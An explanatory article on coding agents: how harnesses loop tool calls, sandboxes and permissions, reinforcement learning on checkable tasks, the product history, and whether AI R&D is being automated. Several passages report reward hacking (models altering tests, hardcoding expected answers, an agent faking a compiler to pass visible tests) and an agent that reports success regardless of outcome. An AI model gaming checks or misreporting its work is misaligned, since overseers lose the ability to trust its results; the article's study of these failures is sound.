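# Coding agents and the automation of AI research

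## What are coding agents, and what would it mean to automate AI research?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks on a computer. It opens and edits files, runs the program to check the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code and writes text in response to its input. On its own, a language model can only write text. Cursor, which sells a coding tool of the same name, describes a coding agent as having three parts: the model, which picks the next step; tools, such as a file editor and a command line (a text window for running programs); and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and turns its output into actions.

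AI companies use these agents in their own work, much of which is writing and running software. This raises the question of whether AI is starting to do the research that produces better AI.

### One bug, three tools

Suppose a sports club keeps its membership list in a small program, and someone in the office reports that the export button leaves the last member off the file. This happens because a loop stops one row early. AI has helped programmers with jobs like this in three forms, which differ in how they divide the work between the programmer and the AI.

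| Step | Code completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the code behind the button | Person | Person | Agent |
| Reproduce the fault | Person | Person | Agent |
| Work out the cause | Person | Assistant, from code the person pastes in | Agent |
| Write the correction | Person starts the line, tool finishes it | Assistant writes it, person copies it across | Agent |
| Run the program's tests | Person | Person, who pastes any error back into the chat | Agent, which tries again if a test fails |
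| Review and accept the change | Person | Person | Person |

Code completion predicts the next words or lines as a programmer types. It saves keystrokes, but the programmer has to find the faulty loop before the tool is of any use. A chat assistant can diagnose the fault if somebody gives it the right piece of code. In its basic form, it can't open the club's files or check that its correction works, so the person has to do both.

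With a coding agent, a programmer only has to pass on a complaint about the software and review the finished change. The agent does the work in between, repeatedly acting and checking the results, which would otherwise have taken the programmer an afternoon.

A single product can span this whole range. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, launched Copilot in 2021 as an autocomplete tool. By 2025 Copilot also had an "agent mode", which edits files while the programmer watches, and a "coding agent", which runs in the cloud, works on reported bugs and submits a tested pull request (a proposed change that waits for review). GitHub calls only the cloud version a "coding agent", though both are agents in the ordinary sense.

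### What people at an AI company do

An AI model is software, so an agent that can repair an export button might also write the program that trains the next model, or the test that shows whether the training worked. How much of an AI researcher's job that would cover depends on how much of the job is work of this kind.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces new and better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes research that makes the systems more capable and research that makes them safer and more secure. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and limited the term to the work such people do. That excludes chip design, although better chips also contribute to AI progress. Even complete automation of AI R&D in this sense would leave factories and power stations unchanged.

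Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of developing AI into two broad kinds. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the model's training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a much finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs a new technology will affect, but it is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest entry, for computer and information research scientists, begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore compiled its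 own list of more than sixty tasks from the research literature and brainstorming. The list separates parts of a task that seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at arithmetic. Someone must first decide whether the idea deserves scarce computing time. The team then designs a trial, perhaps two small models that differ only in their training text, and builds it by writing the code that sorts the text and the test that scores the models. Running the trial means training both models on a cluster of machines and keeping the machines working. Next, the team analyses whether the difference in scores is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand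 times larger. Finally, someone writes a memo to persuade colleagues to change the training mix.

Coding agents entered this process in the build phase, where the work is most like the work on the club's export button. The tasks within each of the other phases vary a good deal. Epoch AI's list has three groups of tasks for the run phase alone: watching training and test runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, maintaining the hardware, and keeping finished models available to customers.

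### A scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI also rated each task by how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below shows how the scale applies to a hypothetical engineer who must look after a training run overnight.

| Level | What it means | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The engineer watches the graphs |
| 1, marginal | AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but the work stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
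| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs; the engineer finds the fault |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer has an agent search for faulty machines, then has it write a repair script, then decides when to restart |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects course and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy and approves the restart it prepares |
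| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

The words "collaborates" and "leads" overstate the AI's role at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the person still makes the decisions and fits the pieces together, so the AI is not a colleague of equal standing. Even at level 4, the request comes from a person, who can also send the result back, so the AI doesn't set the direction. At level 4 the AI takes over the small decisions in the middle of a task, such as which machine to check first or what to try when a repair fails. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes level 4 similarly, as the point where people plausibly no longer need to make the granular decisions on the way to a goal.

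The wording of the scale matters because companies have begun to use it in their reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses it to describe how much of the company's R&D its model Claude performs. Anthropic seems to interpret level 5 more strictly than Epoch AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a level 5 system would identify the problem itself, then solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. OpenAI works from the same task list but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, publishes its agents' success rates for each category of task and gives no automation levels. An agent can have a high success rate on work that a person directs closely, so the two companies' figures can't be converted into each other.

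Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects others to correct the list. Its deeper worry is that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture how that progress happens. Some tasks could also become unnecessary. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may not need the memo at the end of the arithmetic project.

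If we simply count automated tasks, that memo counts as much as the decision to spend a month of computing time. Counting hours doesn't fix this. The researchers Owen interviewed spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project, and one of them stressed that automation could matter much more, or much less, than the hours it saves. A company could truthfully report that AI does nine tenths of its research work even if the remaining tenth almost entirely determines the outcome.

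### Automation, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

People who talk about AI "automating AI research" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for the others.

Automation is a more modest claim than acceleration. Automation means that AI systems do R&D tasks that people used to do, and it is measured by who does the work. Acceleration means that using AI in AI R&D makes AI progress faster, and it is measured by how much more models improve in a year than they would have without that use of AI. A company that speeds up by buying more chips has not shown acceleration in this sense. Chan and colleagues track the extent of automation and the rate of progress separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats acceleration as a separate question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

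Automation can increase without speeding up research. Suppose a laboratory's machines can run 100 experiments a year, and it always has more ideas than it can test. This year its researchers write all the code for the experiments by hand, and next year agents write all of it. Coding is then fully automated, but the machines were already running at capacity, so the laboratory still runs 100 experiments. It learns faster only if it chooses better experiments or reduces the machine time each one needs, so the pace of progress now depends on how the researchers use the time they no longer spend coding.

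AI research could become more automated without progress speeding up. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so that each new improvement takes more work than the last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that growing automation may then be needed just to keep up the current pace. Agents would be doing more every month and making a real difference, since progress would have slowed without them, but models would improve no faster than before.

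Speeding up people's work is different from speeding up AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by the AI safety group Redwood Research to a productivity figure for one of Anthropic's models, treats the two speed-ups as different numbers and uses a separate estimate to get from the first to the second.

The strongest of the three claims is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems that then speed up further development. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through agents, people, automatic tests and computers together, so long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite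 its own code. Heavy use of AI in research does not meet this standard by itself, because agents might make training models cheaper every year without making the research process more efficient. This distinction is central to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

Suppose a company releases a new generation of models every twelve months, and agents cut the interval to nine. If the new models are no more useful for research than the old ones, the interval stays at nine months and the acceleration happens only once. If each generation is a better researcher than the last, the intervals might run nine, seven and five months, with each gain contributing to the next. This feedback loop does not have to end in an explosion, because the gains can get smaller. If the first generation takes three months off the interval, and each later one takes off half as much as the one before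 it, the interval keeps shrinking but never falls below six months.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things, which explains some of the disagreement about whether it has begun. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found it applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on text they produced, agents that edit their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in mid-2026 that this had not happened. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weaker loops, which still involve people, are arguably already under way. These two positions are compatible. The more important disagreement is about how strong the weaker loops are, and whether they will get stronger as people drop out of them.

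### From longer tasks to faster progress

The argument that coding agents could speed up AI progress has four steps. First, agents become able to complete longer tasks on their own. Second, people therefore delegate more work to them, in larger pieces. Third, the extra labour lets AI companies produce more research. Fourth, that research makes AI progress faster. If the resulting models make better agents, those agents can complete even longer tasks, and the cycle repeats.

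Each step could fail separately. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and they test agents on tasks with a clear right answer, which much of real research lacks. Epoch AI contrasts training one small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. An agent could become very good at the first kind of work while its users still did the second themselves. Users might also delegate less because checking a day's worth of an agent's work takes them half a day.

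Delegation adds to research output only if the agents' work is useful. Agents may do jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and people may spend the hours they save on reviewing. Extra output won't improve the next model if experiments wait in a queue for computing time or answer questions that matter little to that model. To speed up the next round of research, the new model also has to be better at research in particular. Improvement only at translation or medical advice would be real progress, but it wouldn't make research faster.

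If AI progress speeds up, that alone won't show that coding agents are the cause, because AI companies may also have bought more chips, hired more people or found a good idea over the same period.

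## How does a coding agent work through a task without a person?

A language model answers one request and then stops. To make it work through a whole task, the harness calls the model again and again, each time sending it the record of the work so far. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a tool and give its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness carries out each call and adds the output to the record. The pseudocode below expands on a four-step outline of this cycle by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*:

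```
record = instructions + descriptions of the tools + the user's request

repeat:
    if record is close to the model's size limit:
        record = a summary of record
    reply = ask the model what to do next, given record
    add reply to record
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the settings allow it, or the user approves it:
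            run it and add its output to record
        else:
            add "not allowed" to record
    if the limit on steps or cost has run out:
        stop
```

The pseudocode has no separate steps for searching, planning or testing because the model chooses these actions, one tool call at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the usual pattern as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, with the phases blending together. A question about the code may only require gathering context, while a bug fix goes through all three phases several times. Some harnesses impose more structure. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of 13 coding agents, finds that 11 of them combine the basic loop with other patterns, such as a fixed planning stage or a cycle of testing and repair.

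### A fix that takes two attempts

The sports club's export button, which leaves the last member off the file, shows the loop at work.

| Stage | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches the project for the word "export" | Three files, one of which contains the code behind the button |
| Read | Opens that file | A loop that stops one row before the end |
| Plan | Notes two steps: write a test that shows the fault, then correct the loop | The plan, now part of the record |
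| Reproduce | Writes a test that exports three members, and runs it | A failure: the file has two rows instead of three |
| Edit | Makes the loop run to the last row | The changed file |
| Test | Runs all the program's tests | The new test passes, but an older one fails: the export crashes on a row with no name |
| Read the error | Opens the older test and the code that imports members from a spreadsheet | Imported lists end in an empty row |
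| Revise | Makes the loop visit every row and skip the empty ones | The changed file |
| Test | Runs all the tests again | Every test passes |
| Stop | Writes a message that explains the change | The harness finds no tool call and ends the loop |

Whoever wrote the original loop stopped it one row early to avoid the empty row in imported lists, which cut off a real member whenever a list had no empty row. The agent's first correction was reasonable given what was in the record at that point. The agent learned about the empty row from the failed test and based its second correction on that. Without the older test, the agent would probably have stopped after its first correction and reported success, and the export would have crashed the next time someone imported a spreadsheet.

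The agent can also stop to ask a question, such as whether the file should include members who haven't paid. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex ends its loop whenever the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. The message may be a final answer or a question.

This means the model itself judges when the work is finished. Some harnesses limit that judgement. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default, and earlier if the model makes five identical tool calls. OpenCode, an open-source agent, asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Hermes, also open source, sends the model back to work if it tries to finish after changing code without running a fresh check.

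### What the harness supplies

A harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the command line, whereas Claude Code had 43 tools. The command line is enough because ordinary command-line programs can search, edit and test code. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, although the developers used different models at different times. Much of the extra code in larger harnesses handles safety, cost and recovery from errors, which matter more when no person is supervising the agent.

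**Permissions.** An agent with access to a command line can delete a project as well as test it, so users can allow a tool, forbid it, or require the agent to ask each time. Whenever the agent asks, it has to wait for a person. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each file edit and command, a mode that lets the agent edit files freely, and a planning mode in which it can't edit source files. Most sessions now start in "auto" mode, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the agent can continue without asking.

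**Isolation.** A sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can reach, so that a bad command does less damage. Developers can also run the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the software it needs. Codex applies its sandbox to its own command-line tool but not to tools that users connect from outside, and OpenCode has permission rules but no sandbox, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, which lets a user undo the edit but not a change that the agent has made to a remote database.

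**Summaries.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The whole record counts towards this limit, including every file the agent has opened and every error message. Since an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request, a long task can fill the window. The harness can then replace the record with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. All five harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* do this. Mini-SWE-Agent doesn't, and it crashes when the record outgrows the window, according to *Inside the Scaffold*. Some harnesses compress the record in stages. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has five, each more aggressive than the last.

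Compaction makes long tasks possible but can lose important information. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries may drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work through long tasks, explains why safety rules are especially likely to be lost. A summary keeps what seems relevant to the current work, and a rule such as "never touch the payments table" doesn't seem relevant until the agent is about to break it.

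A coding agent begins each session with no knowledge of the last one unless it loads that knowledge from files, so users keep lasting instructions in files. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md into every session, and many other agents use one called AGENTS.md. Claude Code also writes its own notes on things such as a user's preferences, and loads the first part of them when a session starts.

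**Subagents and parallel runs.** An agent can start another agent to do part of the job. If the club's program had 500 files, the main agent could send a subagent to find out how imports work. The subagent might read 40 files in its own context window and return one paragraph, so the main agent's window would stay almost empty. Several subagents can also work at the same time. Barbaste and colleagues describe a mode of Claude Code in which a coordinating agent sends workers to research a problem, combines their findings, and then delegates the changes and the checking. Users can also run separate sessions at once, each in its own copy of the project so that two agents don't overwrite the same file.

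### Training on tasks that a program can check

A harness can let a model run tests, but the model must still start them and use the results well. AI companies train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in successful attempts.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one company, Reflection, built training tasks for its first openly released model. Many of the software tasks began as real changes in a software project's history. Reflection used agents to restore the project to its state before the change, install whatever it needed to run, and write a program to check solutions. It kept the task only if the check failed before the original change and passed after it. For larger tasks, an agent removed a working feature from a program, and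 the model in training had to rebuild it. Building training tasks is part of AI R&D, so this is a small example of coding agents helping to produce the next coding agent.

Reflection started with several million tasks in software, mathematics, science and other fields, and kept nearly one million. The model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, using about 10,500 chips. Half of the attempts took less than about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. Other developers have built similar collections of tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 software environments made from real bug reports and pull requests in nine programming languages.

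Training of this kind often compares several attempts at the same task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each. Suppose 16 of the 64 attempts at a task pass and score 1, while the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The simplest version of the method uses these differences to strengthen or weaken the choices made in each attempt. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. This is why Reflection removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for its model.

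Software suits this method because no person has to judge the attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls running code the clearest example of automatic checking, though formal proofs and games with fixed rules also allow it. Public software projects supply a vast number of ready-made tasks because they keep a history of past changes, often with tests. A developer can also copy a project thousands of times and let the model break every copy and start again, which isn't possible with a hospital ward or a sales negotiation.

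Even in mathematics and science, Reflection had to narrow its questions to make them checkable. It kept questions with a short answer and left out any that asked for a written proof or explanation. Some of the remaining questions were still graded inconsistently. If the reference answer was 3.5 metres per second, the grader might accept 3.51 on one attempt and reject it on another, so Reflection rewrote questions to state the units and precision.

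Office work has fewer natural checks. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a coding agent jobs in a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. One task required it to order only from American suppliers. The database had a field for each supplier's country, but the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in suppliers' names. The code ran without an error. The program flagged invalid commands but not poor decisions, and the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. The two models tested date from 2025. Newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but the work itself would still lack this feedback. Similarly, in AI research, tests can show whether the code for an experiment runs correctly, but not whether the experiment was worth running.

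Automatic scoring can also reward a model for passing the tests without doing the job. A model can raise its score by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the code, which researchers call reward hacking. Reflection ran its checks in a separate environment that the model couldn't alter, and had another model inspect the solutions that passed. If the second model found cheating, the attempt got no more reward than a failed one. Reflection had to update the inspection rules during training as the model being trained found new ways to cheat.

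### Why checking matters over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Now suppose tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs them. Only one step in a thousand now leaves an error behind, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. In general, if *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and *N* is the number of steps, the chance of success is

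(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*N*

With a 1% error rate per step, this gives:

| Steps | No errors caught | Half caught and repaired | Nine in ten caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 1% | 8% | 61% |

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any unrepaired error makes the task fail, its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Tests that lead it to repair nine errors in ten raise that to 693 steps, the same improvement as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula to show that a gain in accuracy too small to notice on a single step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

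The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't make errors at later steps more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They planted wrong totals in the record. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the models made, and larger models did no better in this respect. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. That is encouraging for coding agents, which now generally use such models, but adding up numbers is much simpler than changing a large program. The survey *The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. Its evidence suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, with less in between than the formula implies.

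The calculation also assumes that the agent notices each error the tests reveal and fixes it without breaking anything else. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it. These figures probably overstate the difficulty for coding agents, because most of the tasks were questions that required research, with no tests to run, and a sample of failures excludes every run in which an agent recovered. The study also relied on a language model to classify the runs.

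Wang and colleagues use a second calculation to show how much recovery matters. In their example, at each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still going. The numbers are invented, but the example is closer to real work than the simple formula because it lets agents repair an error later instead of at once.

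Tests miss some errors. In the club's program, an export that swapped two members' phone numbers would pass any test that only counted rows, and an agent could rerun that test indefinitely without finding the mistake. Professionally written tests also miss errors. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites earlier research that found incorrect fixes among those that SWE-bench's tests had accepted. The share of errors that tests catch depends on what the people who wrote them thought to check, and the figure of nine in ten may be far too high for a program with few tests.

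Finally, an agent may pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text-processing tool to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the written instructions required. One agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, but instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the visible test inputs.

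Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an agent might try and fail to make two features work together. Either way, someone relying on the visible tests would overestimate how well the code works. The difference was never more than 21 percentage points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some with over 25,000. Size explained only part of the variation, but the pattern suggests that a fixed set of tests becomes less reliable as the job gets bigger, which is when an agent working alone depends on it most.

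## How did coding agents become a kind of product?

By 2023 developers had the main parts of a coding agent: a language model, a command line and a loop to join them. Coding agents took about two more years to become a product that large numbers of people paid for. Over that time, users went from having the products finish a line of code to giving them whole tasks.

### From a line to a job

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. (OpenAI reused the name Codex for its coding agent in 2025.) Copilot completed lines of code and sometimes whole short functions. A wrong suggestion wasted only a few seconds, so Copilot could be useful even though it was often wrong.

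ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a whole function from a plain-language description of what it should do. A person still had to copy the code out of the chat window to run it, and copy any output or errors back in.

AutoGPT was an attempt to do without that person. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released it as free software in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4 came out. The user typed a goal, such as researching a market. GPT-4 wrote a list of subtasks, did one by searching the web or saving a file, read the result and chose the next. AutoGPT quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but few people got finished work out of it. Runs tended to repeat the same searches or drift into subtasks of subtasks, while the user's OpenAI bill grew.

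Nobody had trained GPT-4 for long runs of tool use, and the standard version could take in only about 6,000 words at once, so it lost track of what it had done. Most of the goals people typed in also had no test to catch mistakes, so they built up unnoticed.

Fixing a bug in an existing program is a more manageable goal. In October 2023 a Princeton-led group published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a real issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) and the code base as it stood at the time. Its change counts as a solution if it passes the tests that came with the human programmers' fix. At first, the best model solved 1.96% of the problems. It was given the issue and some files that looked relevant, and had to write its change in one attempt without running any code.

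A Princeton group released SWE-agent in April 2024. It ran a model in a loop with commands designed for a language model instead of a person. Its editor rejected changes that introduced syntax errors, and its search tool returned a short list instead of pages of matches. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 12% of the SWE-bench issues this way, compared with about 1% without the loop. SWE-bench gave companies a single score to compete on, for work that resembled a programmer's job, and most of them soon included their score when they announced a new model.

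Cognition, a start-up, had announced Devin a few weeks earlier as an "AI software engineer". *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Devin with raising the SWE-bench record from 1.96% to 13.86%. Cognition had tested Devin on a random quarter of the problems. The free SWE-agent came close to its score, so Devin wasn't far ahead of what others could build. But customers used it in a new way, giving it a job in a chat message and coming back later for the result. Devin had its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, an editor and a browser. When Cognition opened Devin to all customers that December, prices started at $500 a month.

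Devin still failed on about six of every seven issues. That month Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, reviewed the year in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024). He concluded that agents still hadn't really happened.

### What changed in 2025

The models began to change before the products did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and nearly every other major AI company followed, as Willison recounted in *2025* (2025). Reasoning was especially useful to agents because it let them plan a task before editing the code. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, some developers saved money by having a reasoning model plan the work and cheaper models carry it out.

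Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, along with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and opened it to the general public in May. It ran in the command line on the programmer's computer, where it could use their existing files and tools.

OpenAI's first Codex agent, released in April, was also a command-line program. In May OpenAI added a version that runs in the cloud. The user picks a project in a web browser and describes a task. Codex copies the project to one of OpenAI's machines, works there, and returns a change that the user can turn into a pull request. The user doesn't have to approve commands along the way and can start several tasks without waiting for each to finish. But the user may not notice an early misunderstanding until the end of the task.

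Code editors moved in the same direction. Anysphere's Cursor began as an editor with completion and chat. Its agent mode searches the project, edits several files and runs commands while the programmer watches the changes appear. Editor companies were now competing with Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies they bought their models from. Anysphere and Cognition, which had bought the editor Windsurf, began to build their own models. Google, which already had models, launched an editor, Antigravity, in November. Chinese models that anyone could download, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, gave smaller companies a cheaper alternative, and start-ups such as Replit sold agents to people with little or no coding experience.

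### The models of November 2025

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 within about a week in November 2025. According to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), the model considered best changed five times that month, based mostly on people's impressions.

Many programmers say that agents became useful with these releases. *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* (Willison, 2026) collects several of their accounts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that "coding agents basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of agents, kept giving them jobs that would have taken months by hand, and they kept doing them correctly. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software firm, had found the earlier tools useful but clumsy. He found that an agent could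 now work for an hour and produce a whole website that was flawed but credible.

These are experienced people, but they were reporting impressions, and Woolf and Ford were describing projects of their own that no employer depended on. The companies' benchmark scores, which Willison noted at the time, give a mixed picture:

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
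| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 77.9% | 58.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened for fairness, these two November models scored about the same as one from September. Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher, at 80.9% according to Anthropic. But the test was already becoming a less useful measure, so the lack of a jump is only weak evidence against the date. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the November models were 11 and 15 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5. These results support the date better, although they compare models from different companies.

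Usage rose soon afterwards. Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January. It also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, twice the share of a month earlier. These figures seem to be the best evidence beyond testimony, because they reflect what many people did. But they can't isolate the effect of the November models, because Anthropic also launched more than thirty products and features in January and released a newer model, Opus 4.6, the week before the announcement.

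Coding agents can suddenly become much more useful even if the models improve gradually. Willison suggested that the models had improved incrementally until one improvement brought many harder problems within reach. This is plausible because a small drop in the error rate at each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of finishing it, and someone might well start using an agent once it usually succeeds. On what drove the improvement, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (sahilds1, 2026) quotes Willison's view that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning.

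### The forms on sale in late 2026

| Form | Where the agent works | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | On the user's computer | Sets permissions, can interrupt at any point | Claude Code |
| Editor | In the project open on screen | Watches edits appear and accepts or rejects them | Cursor |
| Cloud | On a rented machine | Reviews the finished change | Codex in the cloud |
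| Team of agents | In several copies of the project at once | Divides up the work, compares results, settles conflicts | Codex desktop app |

Most large products now come in more than one of these forms, so a user can watch an agent closely on one task and leave it alone on the next. Teams of agents are the newest form. By the end of 2025, some products could assign one agent to set up a long job and track its progress while others wrote the code. Anthropic predicted in its *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* that such teams would spread during 2026 and that agents would work for days with only occasional human checks. Its main example of a long run was a single agent that worked for seven hours on a library of 12.5 million lines of code at the Japanese company Rakuten. This is one success that a vendor chose to publicise, so it is weak evidence of how often such runs work.

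Price depends more on how much text the model processes than on the form. Individuals usually buy a subscription with usage limits. Ford, for instance, was paying $200 a month for Claude in early 2026. Businesses often pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that businesses paying per use account for most of Anthropic's revenue.

The cost of a run grows faster than its length because the harness sends the record so far back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the tokens read. Summarizing the record reduces the cost, as do discounts for text that the model has recently processed. Running five agents at once also uses up an allowance roughly five times as fast as running one. A larger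 context window can therefore help customers but also raise their bills. OpenAI cut Codex's window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 in July 2026 after the larger limit caused unexpected billing problems, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

### Users, revenue and a $60 billion purchase

OpenAI has published a series of figures for the number of people who use Codex each week:

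| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex |
| 3 June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | About 20 million | Coding and work agents |

The April figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users*. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) and Buntz's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom* (2026) both attribute the June figure of 5 million to OpenAI. About a fifth of those users were not software developers.

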